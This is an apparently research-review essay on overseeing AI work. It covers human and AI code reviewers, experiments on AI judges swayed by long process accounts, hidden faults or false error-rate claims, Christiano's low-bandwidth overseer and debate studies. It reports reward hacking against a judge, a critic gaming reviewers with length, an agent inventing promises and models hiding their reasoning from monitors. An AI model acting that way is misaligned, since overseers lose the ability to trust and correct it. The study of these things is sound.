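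Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, these shares imply that about nine times as many received no human review, and about four times as many received no written comment from a human reviewer. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read code carefully and approve it without comment, but the number of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer grew only about 1.7-fold, so close human review probably grew much more slowly than the amount of code.

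Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because the share of reverts would probably have risen if reviewers had begun to let through many more changes that immediately broke the product.

The revert rate is weak evidence about defects that nobody notices. A change gets reverted only if it is flawed, gets through review, causes trouble that someone traces back to it, and is easier to undo than to patch. For example, if 5% of 1,000 changes are flawed and reviewers miss 40% of those, 20 flaws get through. If 30% of these lead to a revert, there are 6 reverts, or 0.6% of changes. If output then doubles and 5% of changes are still flawed, but reviewers miss 60% of the flaws and only 20% of the missed flaws lead to a revert because fewer people are reading the code, there are 12 reverts.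 That is still 0.6% of changes, but 60 flaws have got through instead of 20.

The company's data fit this explanation, but they also fit a more hopeful one, in which better models made fewer mistakes and the AI reviewers caught the ones people no longer looked for. At the level of AI use in April 2026, the number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and his colleagues cannot tell whether the additional fixes repaired old code or new. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, which is weak evidence against a surge in new defects. But some defects could take longer to surface, since a program that ignores refunds might run for months before a customer complained.

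Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that quick approvals could also affect training. If developers treat approval as a sign of success, models will learn to produce work that tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. This is an argument about what could happen. The mechanism is the same as in Wen's experiment, except that the reviewers are busy staff rather than paid raters.

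Mitchell and colleagues list, as one remedy, planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Unlike a revert count, this measures the hit rate directly, and reviewers' verdicts on sound changes would supply the false alarm rate. The planted errors would have to resemble the ones that reviewers now miss. If a company planted only crashes and failed tests, its reviewers could have an excellent hit rate and still approve every program that failed to account for refunds.

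## AI reviewers given longer accounts or more chances to look

At the software company where developers doubled their output, AI tools ended up reviewing more of the code changes than people did. One frontier AI agent now typically monitors another by reading its actions and written reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A person who checks after an AI reviewer may see only the work it rejected, or only its verdict. A flaw the AI reviewer misses may then never reach that person, and each false alarm takes up some of their time.

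With AI reviewers, researchers can also control exactly what the reviewer sees. They can show a model the same case many times with one phrase changed, and in a fresh session the model neither remembers the earlier version nor gets tired. Two experiments from autumn 2026 used this control. One lengthened the account of how an assistant had done its work while keeping the evidence the same, and the other changed how much of the evidence the reviewer could look up.

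### A French restaurant in Nashville

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks built from real customer reviews. In each task, the recommended restaurant either meets all of the user's criteria or fails exactly one.

One user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with good food, good service and a modest price. The reviewer sees four candidates with their price tiers, and seven excerpts from customer reviews. Le Sel, in the second of four price tiers, is a correct answer. Chateau West, in the third tier, is too expensive for this request, and one customer complains of an "$80 substandard meal for two". The assistant recommends Le Sel in one version of the task and Chateau West in the other.

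The researchers then varied the "procedural trace", a written account of the steps that the assistant claims to have taken. There were four levels:

- No account.
- A four-step summary, which ends with the choice of the best overall match.
- A seven-step account that goes through the criteria one at a time and reports that the restaurant meets each of them.
- An eight-step account in which the assistant also claims to have re-examined the evidence on one particular criterion. In the wrong version, this is the criterion that the restaurant breaks, so the claim is false.

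The same templates produced the accounts for right and wrong recommendations, so the accounts gave no evidence of whether a recommendation was right, and an ideal reviewer would have ignored them. The experiment produced 4,551 usable judgments. The table pools the five models' results for the half of the experiment in which the excerpts did not name the restaurant they described.

| Account | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
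|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four steps | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Seven steps | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Eight steps, with claimed re-check | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

As the accounts got longer, the models became less accurate only because they wrongly rejected more of the correct recommendations. They still caught 99% to 100% of the flawed ones, and correctly named the criterion that the restaurant broke in 98% of those cases.

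The d′ values are not precise to two decimal places, because when a reviewer catches almost everything, d′ depends on a few misses and on the log-linear correction. A reviewer with no misses in about 285 judgments could still have a true miss rate of 1%, which would make d′ about 2.1 instead of 2.7. Sensitivity may therefore have changed somewhat in either direction, but the evidence that false alarms rose is much stronger.

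The most affected model, Qwen3-Next 80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the longest. Across all models and both ways of displaying the evidence, each increase in detail raised the odds of a false alarm by about 44%, so a reviewer that wrongly rejected 40% of correct work would reject 49% after one increase. The large jump came when the account began to list the criteria one by one, perhaps because each claim gave the reviewer something else to verify. Length alone does not explain the rise, because the eight-step account caused no more false alarms than the seven-step one.

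Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the extra suspicion from the seven-step account is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only 5% of recommendations were wrong, a missed error would have to do about 285 times as much harm.

More rejections would also leave less time for a person to check each one. Suppose an AI reviewer screens 1,000 pieces of work, 50 of them flawed, and someone has ten hours to look at everything it rejects. At the rates for no account, the reviewer would reject about 420 pieces, leaving 86 seconds for each. At the rates for the seven-step account, which contains no evidence, it would reject 620, leaving 58 seconds for each, or about a third less.

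### Labels that tie evidence to its subject

Without names on the excerpts, a model judging Le Sel could read the complaint about the $80 meal but be unable to determine whether it concerned Le Sel or one of its rivals. The model could still catch Chateau West from the price tier, which probably helped keep the hit rate so high. Real systems lose this kind of information too. For example, a dashboard that collects every complaint about price keeps the customers' words but may drop the restaurant's name.

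In the other half of the experiment, Chen and colleagues added a label such as "about: Chateau West" to each excerpt and changed nothing else. The table shows false alarm rates for the three models that reacted most to the accounts.

| Reviewer | No labels: no account → longest | Labels: no account → longest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
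| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The labels cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds across the five models, but false alarms still rose as the accounts grew longer.

Without labels, the models explained about 60% of their 592 false alarms by saying they could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. With labels, no model gave this reason. If labelling had simply removed those rejections, about 240 false alarms would have remained, but there were 342. Rejections because no review confirmed some criterion rose from about 60 to about 170. Some models apparently kept rejecting the same recommendations but gave a different reason, so a stated reason is only a rough guide to what caused a rejection.

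Treating "not confirmed" as "wrong" is a poor rule for restaurant reviews, since few customers write that a meal was within budget. The same mistake occurs in other tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists several ways in which AI judges wrongly fail phone-operating agents that have done their task. For example, a judge may require visual confirmation of an action such as a deletion, even though the final state is consistent with success, or it may rely too much on the last screenshot and miss evidence from earlier steps.

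### The two models that barely moved

The other two reviewers were Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which were frontier models when the researchers chose them. Without labels, false alarms rose from 22% to 30% for one and from 26% to 37% for the other, but neither showed a clear rise with labels.

The experiment does not show why two of the five models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were steadier than the others. The five differ in size, developer, training and whether their weights are public, and the two steady ones come from the same company. Chen and colleagues could rule out only one explanation, that Opus 4.7 was steady because it ran with a different randomness setting, because Opus 4.6 was just as steady with the same setting as the other models.

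The two models may still have been affected. For Opus 4.6 without labels, each step raised the odds of a false alarm by an estimated 15%, but the 95% interval runs from a 16% fall to a 58% rise. That range includes the 44% average rise for all five models. Nineteen tasks are too few to distinguish a small effect from none.

The models also differed in how much less confident they were when wrong. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it wrongly rejected a correct recommendation than when it accepted one. Qwen3-Next's average reported confidence was nearly the same in both cases, at 94.4 for wrong rejections and 94.9 for correct acceptances.

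### Other ways to move the threshold

A reviewer's accuracy can depend on what it is asked to write as well as on what it reads. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models rejected more correct programs when the prompt asked them to explain their verdict and propose a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found a smaller effect. The newer models rejected 10.6% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict and 16.0% when they also had to explain it and propose a fix. They missed about 1% of buggy programs either way.

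Many of those rejections were justified. Farrag searched for inputs that would break the supposedly correct programs and found that dozens of the programs were defective. With corrected labels, the false alarm rates were 3.7% and 5.9%. The restaurant study might benefit from a similar search. Its tasks were validated by hand, but when the excerpts had labels, nearly half of the false alarms cited actual evidence against the restaurant.

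Extra text can also make a reviewer more lenient. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had three models check solutions to mathematics problems. Some prompts included an earlier exchange in which the same model had audited and repaired a different solution. Compared with an equally long exchange about something else, this lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points, depending on the model and the wording. It did not detectably improve d′, which measures how well the models distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones. Letting two of the models reason before they answered cut false alarms from around 20% to 6%, but the earlier exchange still lowered the rate by about the same proportion. More reasoning therefore doesn't obviously explain why the two Opus models were steady.

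### Faults outside the reviewer's view

In all these cases, the reviewer could see the work. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what happens when it cannot. A scripted customer-support agent handled refund requests, and Mohammadi planted a single fault in some of its runs. In 200 of the 300 faulty runs, the fault did not change the final reply to the customer. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

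A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching faultless runs exactly as often, so its d′ was zero. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 faultless runs.

The model did not always use what it could see. In another 50 runs, the agent did everything properly but added an invented promise to its reply, such as saying it had cancelled a subscription. The step-by-step reviewer missed 41 of these, although it could see that no such step had taken place. Mohammadi also took the majority verdict of three attempts, but this brought no measurable improvement because the attempts mostly missed the same cases.

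Reasoning steps can help a reviewer only if the model writes them down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Nine lines of company accounts

A reviewer can often make a few checks without seeing everything, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) measured how much each check helps. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, received a short brief with the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, such as a number from an earlier quarter or from another company. The reviewer could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. The accounts were newer than the models' training data, so the reviewer could not rely on memory.

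With no lookups, the reviewer caught none of the errors. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup added 32 percentage points, and later ones added an average of eight or nine each.

A single random lookup would have exposed the error 15% of the time. (This is more than one in nine, presumably because more than one line can expose some errors, such as a wrong profit margin.) The reviewer did about twice as well as chance with its first lookup. The brief probably helped it choose which line to look up. The reviewer was best at catching figures copied from another company, which left the same number in the brief twice.

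The reviewer's advantage over chance seems to shrink after the first lookup. If no error shows up in more than two lines, three different lines picked at random would expose roughly 42% of the errors, not far below the reviewer's 48%. With only 25 faulty briefs for each number of lookups, these comparisons are uncertain. The 32% is eight catches out of 25, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 54%.

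The results include no false alarm rate for these briefs, so d′ cannot be calculated. But greater suspicion alone cannot explain the extra catches, because a catch required the reviewer to restore the true figure. More lookups therefore improved detection, whereas the longer accounts of restaurant choices mainly shifted the criterion. In a separate part of the experiment, the reviewer checked every line of 20 sound briefs and changed nothing.

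### How long to keep looking

Lijo also asks when a reviewer should stop, using a formula from naval search theory of the 1940s. Suppose that the work is flawed with probability q, and that V minutes of checking would find the flaw with probability

1 − e^(−V/κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw that is there. After V minutes without success, the planned check still leaves a chance of q × e^(−V/κ) that a flaw gets through. One more minute removes about 1/κ of that chance. If a missed flaw costs c minutes later and repairing it now costs R, the extra minute is worth spending as long as the remaining chance is above

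κ / (c − R)

With κ at 5 minutes, c at 600 and R at 10, the limit is 0.85%. A reviewer who follows this rule lets through errors at a rate of 0.85% whether the AI's error rate is 5% or 20%. A more accurate AI therefore saves checking time but does not reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below the limit, when checking stops.

To see how a model decides how much to check, Lijo told it in the prompt that each lookup takes 3 minutes, that a missed error loses 10 hours, and what share of briefs were wrong. Checking all nine lines takes 27 minutes, so it beats checking nothing when more than 4.5% of briefs are wrong. The reviewer did this calculation but largely ignored the options in between, making either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. At an error rate of 5%, a single lookup would have been better by about four minutes per brief.

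### A false track record

The time assigned to checking also made the reviewer vulnerable to a false claim about how often the work was wrong. Lijo gave the reviewer 40 briefs, 12 of which were wrong. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer caught all 12 errors. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the reviewer made no lookups for 29 briefs and caught only three errors. By the prompt's time figures, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief and lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

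Adding a warning to the prompt that track records should be treated as unverified hardly helped, and the reviewer still missed seven of the 12 errors. In 26 of the 40 reviews, it noted that the 3% figure was unverified but then checked nothing. Across the whole test, whenever the reviewer looked at a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error.

The claims in the restaurant study could change only how the models judged the evidence, because all of it was already on the screen. When looking at evidence uses up resources, a claim can also lead a reviewer to look at less of it, which lowers detection. A long account of careful checking might have a similar effect on a reviewer that has to spend resources on its own checks, but neither experiment tested this.

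A reviewer can justify skipping checks by first counting errors. If 67 briefs in a row are fully inspected and found correct, the reviewer can be 95% confident that fewer than 4.5% of briefs are wrong. In Lijo's tests, the cheaper model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts.

### People and AI reviewers

The restaurant study had no human reviewers, so none of these percentages applies to people. Detailed accounts may even have the opposite effect on people. They made the study's models more suspicious, while people who reviewed web agents often accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable. The tasks also differed, since many of the web agents' errors were hard to find and the restaurant errors were in plain view.

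The lookup experiment is an even weaker guide to how people behave. Its reviewer had exact prices in its prompt and could check a ninth line as carefully as the first. People seldom know what a missed error will cost, they tire, and they may stop partway through a check, which this reviewer almost never did. The d′ of zero for hidden faults does apply to people, because it depends only on the fault being absent from the view. The effect of longer accounts could be tested on people, since Chen and colleagues' 19 tasks are short enough to give them in the same eight versions.

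## Overseers given very little to read on purpose

In every case so far, people accepted limits on what reviewers saw in order to save time or effort. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued for such limits as a safety measure. The more a reviewer reads from an AI system, the more chances the system has to show them something that warps their judgment. If the reviewer can receive only a small set of possible messages, other people can test those messages beforehand.

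Blackwell's theorem, which favours the fuller view, assumes that reading leaves the reader's judgment intact. Christiano's worry is that it might not.

### Breaking questions into harmless pieces

The proposal is part of a training scheme called iterated amplification, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) summarises. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones, an AI system answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers train the system on the result, which lets it answer somewhat harder questions, and then repeat the process. The person is the overseer, because the system learns from what they would conclude with its help.

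A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much as it can in a set time, perhaps 15 minutes or a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only messages from a small, fixed set. It cannot read anything larger, but it can pass it on to another copy of itself.

Christiano argues for the low-bandwidth version in *universality and security amplification*. He uses "attack" to mean a sequence of messages that makes a normally cooperative person stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. A vote among ten copies of the same person wouldn't protect against this, because the argument would work on all ten. But if the group splits every question into pieces simpler than the simplest attack, none of its members will ever read an attack.

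To say how simple a piece is, Christiano imagines drawing queries at random by a mixture of ordinary ways of thinking up questions. If μ(Q) is the probability of drawing query Q, its complexity is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

A query that turns up once in 10⁸ draws has a complexity of about 27 bits. Because probabilities add up to 1, at most 10⁸ queries can be that simple, so a limit on complexity also limits the number of possible messages.

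Half of the draws come from taking a random query and picking one of the subqueries that would help answer it. A subquery that helps answer many queries is therefore likely to be drawn, so it counts as simple. For example, "When did this happen?" helps establish whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each query has 16 subqueries, a subquery is simpler than the original query once it leaves out more than about five bits of information about that query.

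If every subquery leaves out ten bits, so that complexity falls by five at each split, a 100-bit question takes 15 rounds of splitting to get below 27 bits. That produces 16¹⁵ pieces, or about 10¹⁸, which is more than anyone could answer. The scheme relies on training to avoid this work, because a system that has learned to answer questions of one size does not have to split them again.

Christiano feels "pretty safe" with 10⁸ possible queries, "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and unsure about the range between. These limits are about 27 and 100 bits, or roughly 5 and 21 random letters. The lower limit is based on what people could test. Someone who invents a query every 30 seconds for a working year produces about 200,000, and ten people produce 2 million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so the ten could match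 at least 20 million random queries. These are informed guesses, and the upper limit has even less support.

An overseer with 10⁸ possible inputs could in principle be replaced by a lookup table with 100 million rows. At 30 seconds per row, 400 people could fill it in within a year, and the finished table would be immune to flattery and blackmail. But everything the system learns to do would have to be achievable by consulting this one table repeatedly. Any reason to doubt that a task can be done this way is also a reason to doubt that a low-bandwidth overseer could manage it.

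### What the overseer can no longer do

People can apply some of their knowledge only to whole tasks. A translator who learned French from thousands of examples cannot write down everything they know, and uses it only when reading a full sentence. Christiano takes this example from Wei Dai, a critic of the scheme, and accepts that translations get worse if no translator ever sees the whole sentence, and that after enough splitting the group may know no French at all and have to fall back on a dictionary. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion most common queries.

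Christiano replies that the system can learn what it lacks from outside sources, such as books and human experts. But the same problem then applies to the experts, as Christiano partly concedes. An expert who sees the whole sentence could be manipulated, and one who sees only fragments cannot use their expertise either.

Losing French might be tolerable, but it is more worrying to lose the understanding of requests that people have and can't put into words. Someone who asks an assistant to make them some money doesn't mean that it should break into a bank, and a human helper knows this without consulting a rule. An overseer who reads only fragments is likely to take them literally, so the restriction may weaken the judgment it was meant to protect.

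Questions that look harmless separately can also lead to harmful behaviour when their answers are combined. In Christiano's example, one overseer asks "What does the user want?" and another asks which behaviour is best given the answer. Together they can produce a system that single-mindedly pursues a mistaken estimate of what the user wants, without any individual overseer having seen anything wrong.

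Another objection is that a system with low-bandwidth overseers could not compete. If one developer's overseers read whole documents and another's read 27 bits at a time, the first developer will probably have the more capable system, and few companies would choose the second approach. Christiano hopes that a small core of simple questions is enough for a large group to build up any ability it needs. Finding such a core would be a major discovery about intelligence, and nobody has done so. Developers could instead filter out dangerous inputs and let overseers read the rest freely, but the filter would then have to recognise attacks.

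Whether the restriction is worth this much depends on how easily people who read more are misled. The most relevant evidence comes from experiments on debate, which also limits what the judge reads but adds a second AI to object.

### Two debaters and one pixel

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

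In a debate, the judge doesn't need to hear every argument. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes two weeks. A full case for either place would include beaches, prices and weather, but the debaters pursue only the line of argument they think will decide the matter.

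Irving and colleagues demonstrate this with a photograph of a cat or a dog that both debaters can see and the judge cannot. Each debater may reveal a single pixel during the whole game. Suppose the picture shows a cat, and Bob has to argue for a dog:

1. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
2. Bob cannot admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is lying in grass and the green is a blade of it.
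3. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and that there is no green there.
4. Bob must now give up the grass or claim that a particular spot is green. If he makes the claim, Alice reveals that pixel and wins.

Often neither debater has to reveal a pixel, because if Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't reveal one to contradict her, he has in effect conceded the point. A colour photograph of a million pixels contains about 24 million bits before compression, and the judge needs to verify at most 48 of them. However, the judge reads the whole conversation, so debate limits the evidence the judge has to check far more than it limits the words that might persuade the judge.

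Irving and colleagues played this game only informally and found it "extremely difficult to lie". They also ran a measured experiment with handwritten digits, in which an AI judge saw only a few pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the six pixels, and the dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

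The honest player's success depended heavily on the rule about committing in advance. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest player won 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. When the liar won, it was usually by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only the pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest player could not show that a stroke needed for an 8 was missing, even though this was visible in the full picture.

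### Why one step can settle a long computation

The theory behind debate comes from the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. The judge is modeled as a program H that can do only a modest amount of work, so by itself it can answer only easy questions. If an AI may supply a solution x for it to check, the judge can also settle puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. If a second AI may answer with an objection y, the judge can settle any question of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts?" Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions the judge can settle. If the number of rounds grows in step with the size of the question, debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of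 time.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the counting of prime numbers. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 169. Bob asks her to divide the count, and she says 95 below 500 and 74 above. The true figure for the upper half is 73, so Bob challenges her count for that half. She divides it again, and he again picks the half where her count is wrong. After about ten rounds she is claiming that a single number, say 561, is prime. The judge, who has only had to check some addition, finds that 561 is 3 × 11 × 17. Exposing a false count of the primes below 10¹⁸ would take about 60 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

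Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how many bits the judge has to read. In their version, Alice writes out the result of every step in a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result Alice gave for that step, and the two values that went into it. For a computation of m steps, this takes

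log₂(m) + 3

bits. A million steps need 23 bits, and a judge who could read 27 bits, about the size Christiano considered safe, could rule on some 16 million steps. The paper proves that every problem debate can efficiently decide needs only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. It also proves that when the answer depends on every bit of the input, no method can do much better.

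The debaters in these proofs have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a more realistic version in which the debaters also have limited computing power and the judge rules on a single disputed claim.

### Judges who could not read the story

To test debate on people, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, arranged this with science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Two debaters who had read the story defended opposing answers to a hard question about it, before a judge who had not read it. Each turn could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, most of them members of New York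 University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

For comparison, in other sessions a single "consultant" argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge saw as much text per round as in a debate.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of stories with AI debaters, mainly GPT-4 Turbo. Debate transcripts had three rounds and at most 900 words. The judges were 21 trained people and, separately, AI models without access to the story.

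| Judges and debaters | No help | One consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael: people judging people | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael: people judging GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan: people judging AI | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan: AI judging AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Judges of debates between humans saw 3.5% of the story on average and finished in 2.7 rounds, while judges who questioned a human consultant saw 5.8% and took 4 rounds. The debate judges were more accurate despite reading less. If the flaw to detect is a wrong answer, their 84% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 2.0, compared with about 1.4 for judges who questioned a human consultant.

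The judges were right most of the time, but when they were wrong they were often very sure, which hurt their scores. Michael and colleagues scored them on the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. A judge who stopped immediately and said 50–50 would have scored −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better, and judges of human consultants averaged −1.24.

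Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In about half of the mistakes with a consultant, the consultant hid the key passage and the judge never got them to reveal it. In a debate, the opponent could quote it. Nearly half of the mistakes in debates arose because the honest debater missed a useful piece of evidence, and in a quarter of them the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Khan's judges who could steer the debate by asking questions did no better than those who only read the transcript.

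### Persuasion with and without an opponent

These experiments suggest how far a persuasive adviser can mislead a judge. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived Michael's judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time, but it was not skilled at deception, and later models are likely to be better. Khan's team made consultants more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. As the consultants became more persuasive, their AI judge became less accurate.

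With two debaters, the same treatment made the judge more accurate. Both sides became more convincing, but the side with the right answer gained more. A likely reason is that the story contains more passages that support the right answer, so a better search finds more arguments for it. Khan and colleagues caution that their models had been trained to be honest and may have argued for falsehoods less inventively than a deceptive system would.

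This evidence concerns ordinary mistakes about a story, not arguments that turn someone against their own project. Experiments of this size could hardly rule out such arguments. Even if none of the 6,476 human judgments that Khan's team collected involved one, the true rate could still be about one in 2,000, and Christiano's limit concerns attacks that might occur once in 10⁸ queries. Irving and colleagues think it unlikely that a single short sentence could take over a person's mind. If they are right, keeping each turn short gives the other debater time to warn the judge.

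There is now direct evidence that shorter messages can prevent a milder kind of manipulation, at least of AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. The same model also played a critic, which received more reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. At first the critic's objections grew longer, and it won almost every time because length swayed the judge. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining some points as clearly as it could have, a smaller version of the drawback that Christiano's overseer faces.

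With the limit in place, debate worked better than a judge with no critic. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The longer reliability matters more than the two-point gain because, on tasks that nobody can grade, a developer would not know when to stop training before accuracy began to fall.

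### Where debate has failed to help

Debate has had a mixed record. The earliest tests with the same stories, which Kenton and colleagues review, used debates of only one or two turns and found no benefit. Michael's comparison using GPT-4 also found debate no better than a consultant, partly because the model kept repeating quotations.

More recent studies have tested judges who already hold an opinion. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19 claims. Among those with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate, but fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a session with a consultant. The benefit of debate was smaller for people sceptical of the scientific consensus.

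In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about obscure scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 had three turns each of up to 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not change significantly with a consultant (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

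That is a real improvement on what these judges believed beforehand, but 57.6% is not far above guessing. It corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, compared with more than 2 for Khan's human judges. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would put the 95% interval at about 47% to 68%. When other judges read a debate and then answered a related question, their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Combining several judges' weighted votes gave 65.3% accuracy.

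The likeliest reason for the gap between the two studies is that Carro's debaters had no way to prove anything. Khan's debaters could use quotations that the software had checked against the story. Khan and colleagues say that without these, the dishonest side could simply have made up a different story. Carro's judges had to decide between two fluent accounts of a subject they did not know. (The subjects and the judges' starting beliefs also differed, so this comparison is suggestive only.)

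Debate improved accuracy less for Carro's AI judges than for people, and it made some of the AI judges less accurate. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% when the researchers had not given it a prior belief. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and could still be persuaded to abandon a correct answer. Jain and colleagues found that their debate display did not help fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves. They read the earlier research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

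The gap in ability between judge and debater can also become too wide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of oversight methods across four games. Debate did best for a given gap, but every method succeeded less often as the system under review grew stronger.

### When a few bits are enough

A short message from an opponent can be strong evidence, unlike an agent's summary of its own work, because the opponent loses if the judge looks where it points and finds nothing. Suppose the engineer has 1,000 overnight code changes to approve, 50 of them flawed, and a second AI names one line in the log for each change. This AI is rewarded only when she rejects a change. If the log has 8,000 lines, naming one line conveys about 13 bits of information.

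The second AI will object to every change, because it gets no reward for staying silent. The result therefore depends on how well she can judge the line it names. Suppose it finds the real flaw in 90% of the flawed changes, she recognises that flaw 90% of the time, and she upholds 5% of the baseless objections. She would then catch about 40 of the 50 flaws and raise about 48 false alarms, for a d′ of 2.5. If she doesn't understand the line and can only go by which side sounds more convincing, she may do no better than Carro's judges. At 57.6% accuracy on both sound and flawed changes, she would catch 29 flaws and raise about 400 false alarms.

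The second AI must also be a real and capable opponent. If both systems benefit when the work is approved, for instance because one company trains them to ship products, the overseer learns nothing from the lack of an objection. Two copies of the same model can share a blind spot even when their rewards are opposed. According to Kenton and colleagues, other researchers found that when the debaters aren't trained for the task, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

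Some flaws can't be shown by pointing to a single line. Irving and colleagues give the example of a simulation in which chance affects every step. Suppose Alice runs one with 1,000 steps and nudges the random part of each in her favour by a tenth of a standard deviation. Any single step looks normal, and a judge who inspects one has a d′ of 0.1. But the nudges add up to a final result about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 runs. Bob knows that the result is rigged, but no single step proves it. He could ask the judge to look at the sum of all the random parts, but in a complicated simulation there may be no simple total that reveals the rigging. A mathematical proof written for a computer to check doesn't have this problem, since a false proof must contain at least one step that is plainly wrong.

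## Mathematical proofs that arrive with a computer-checked certificate

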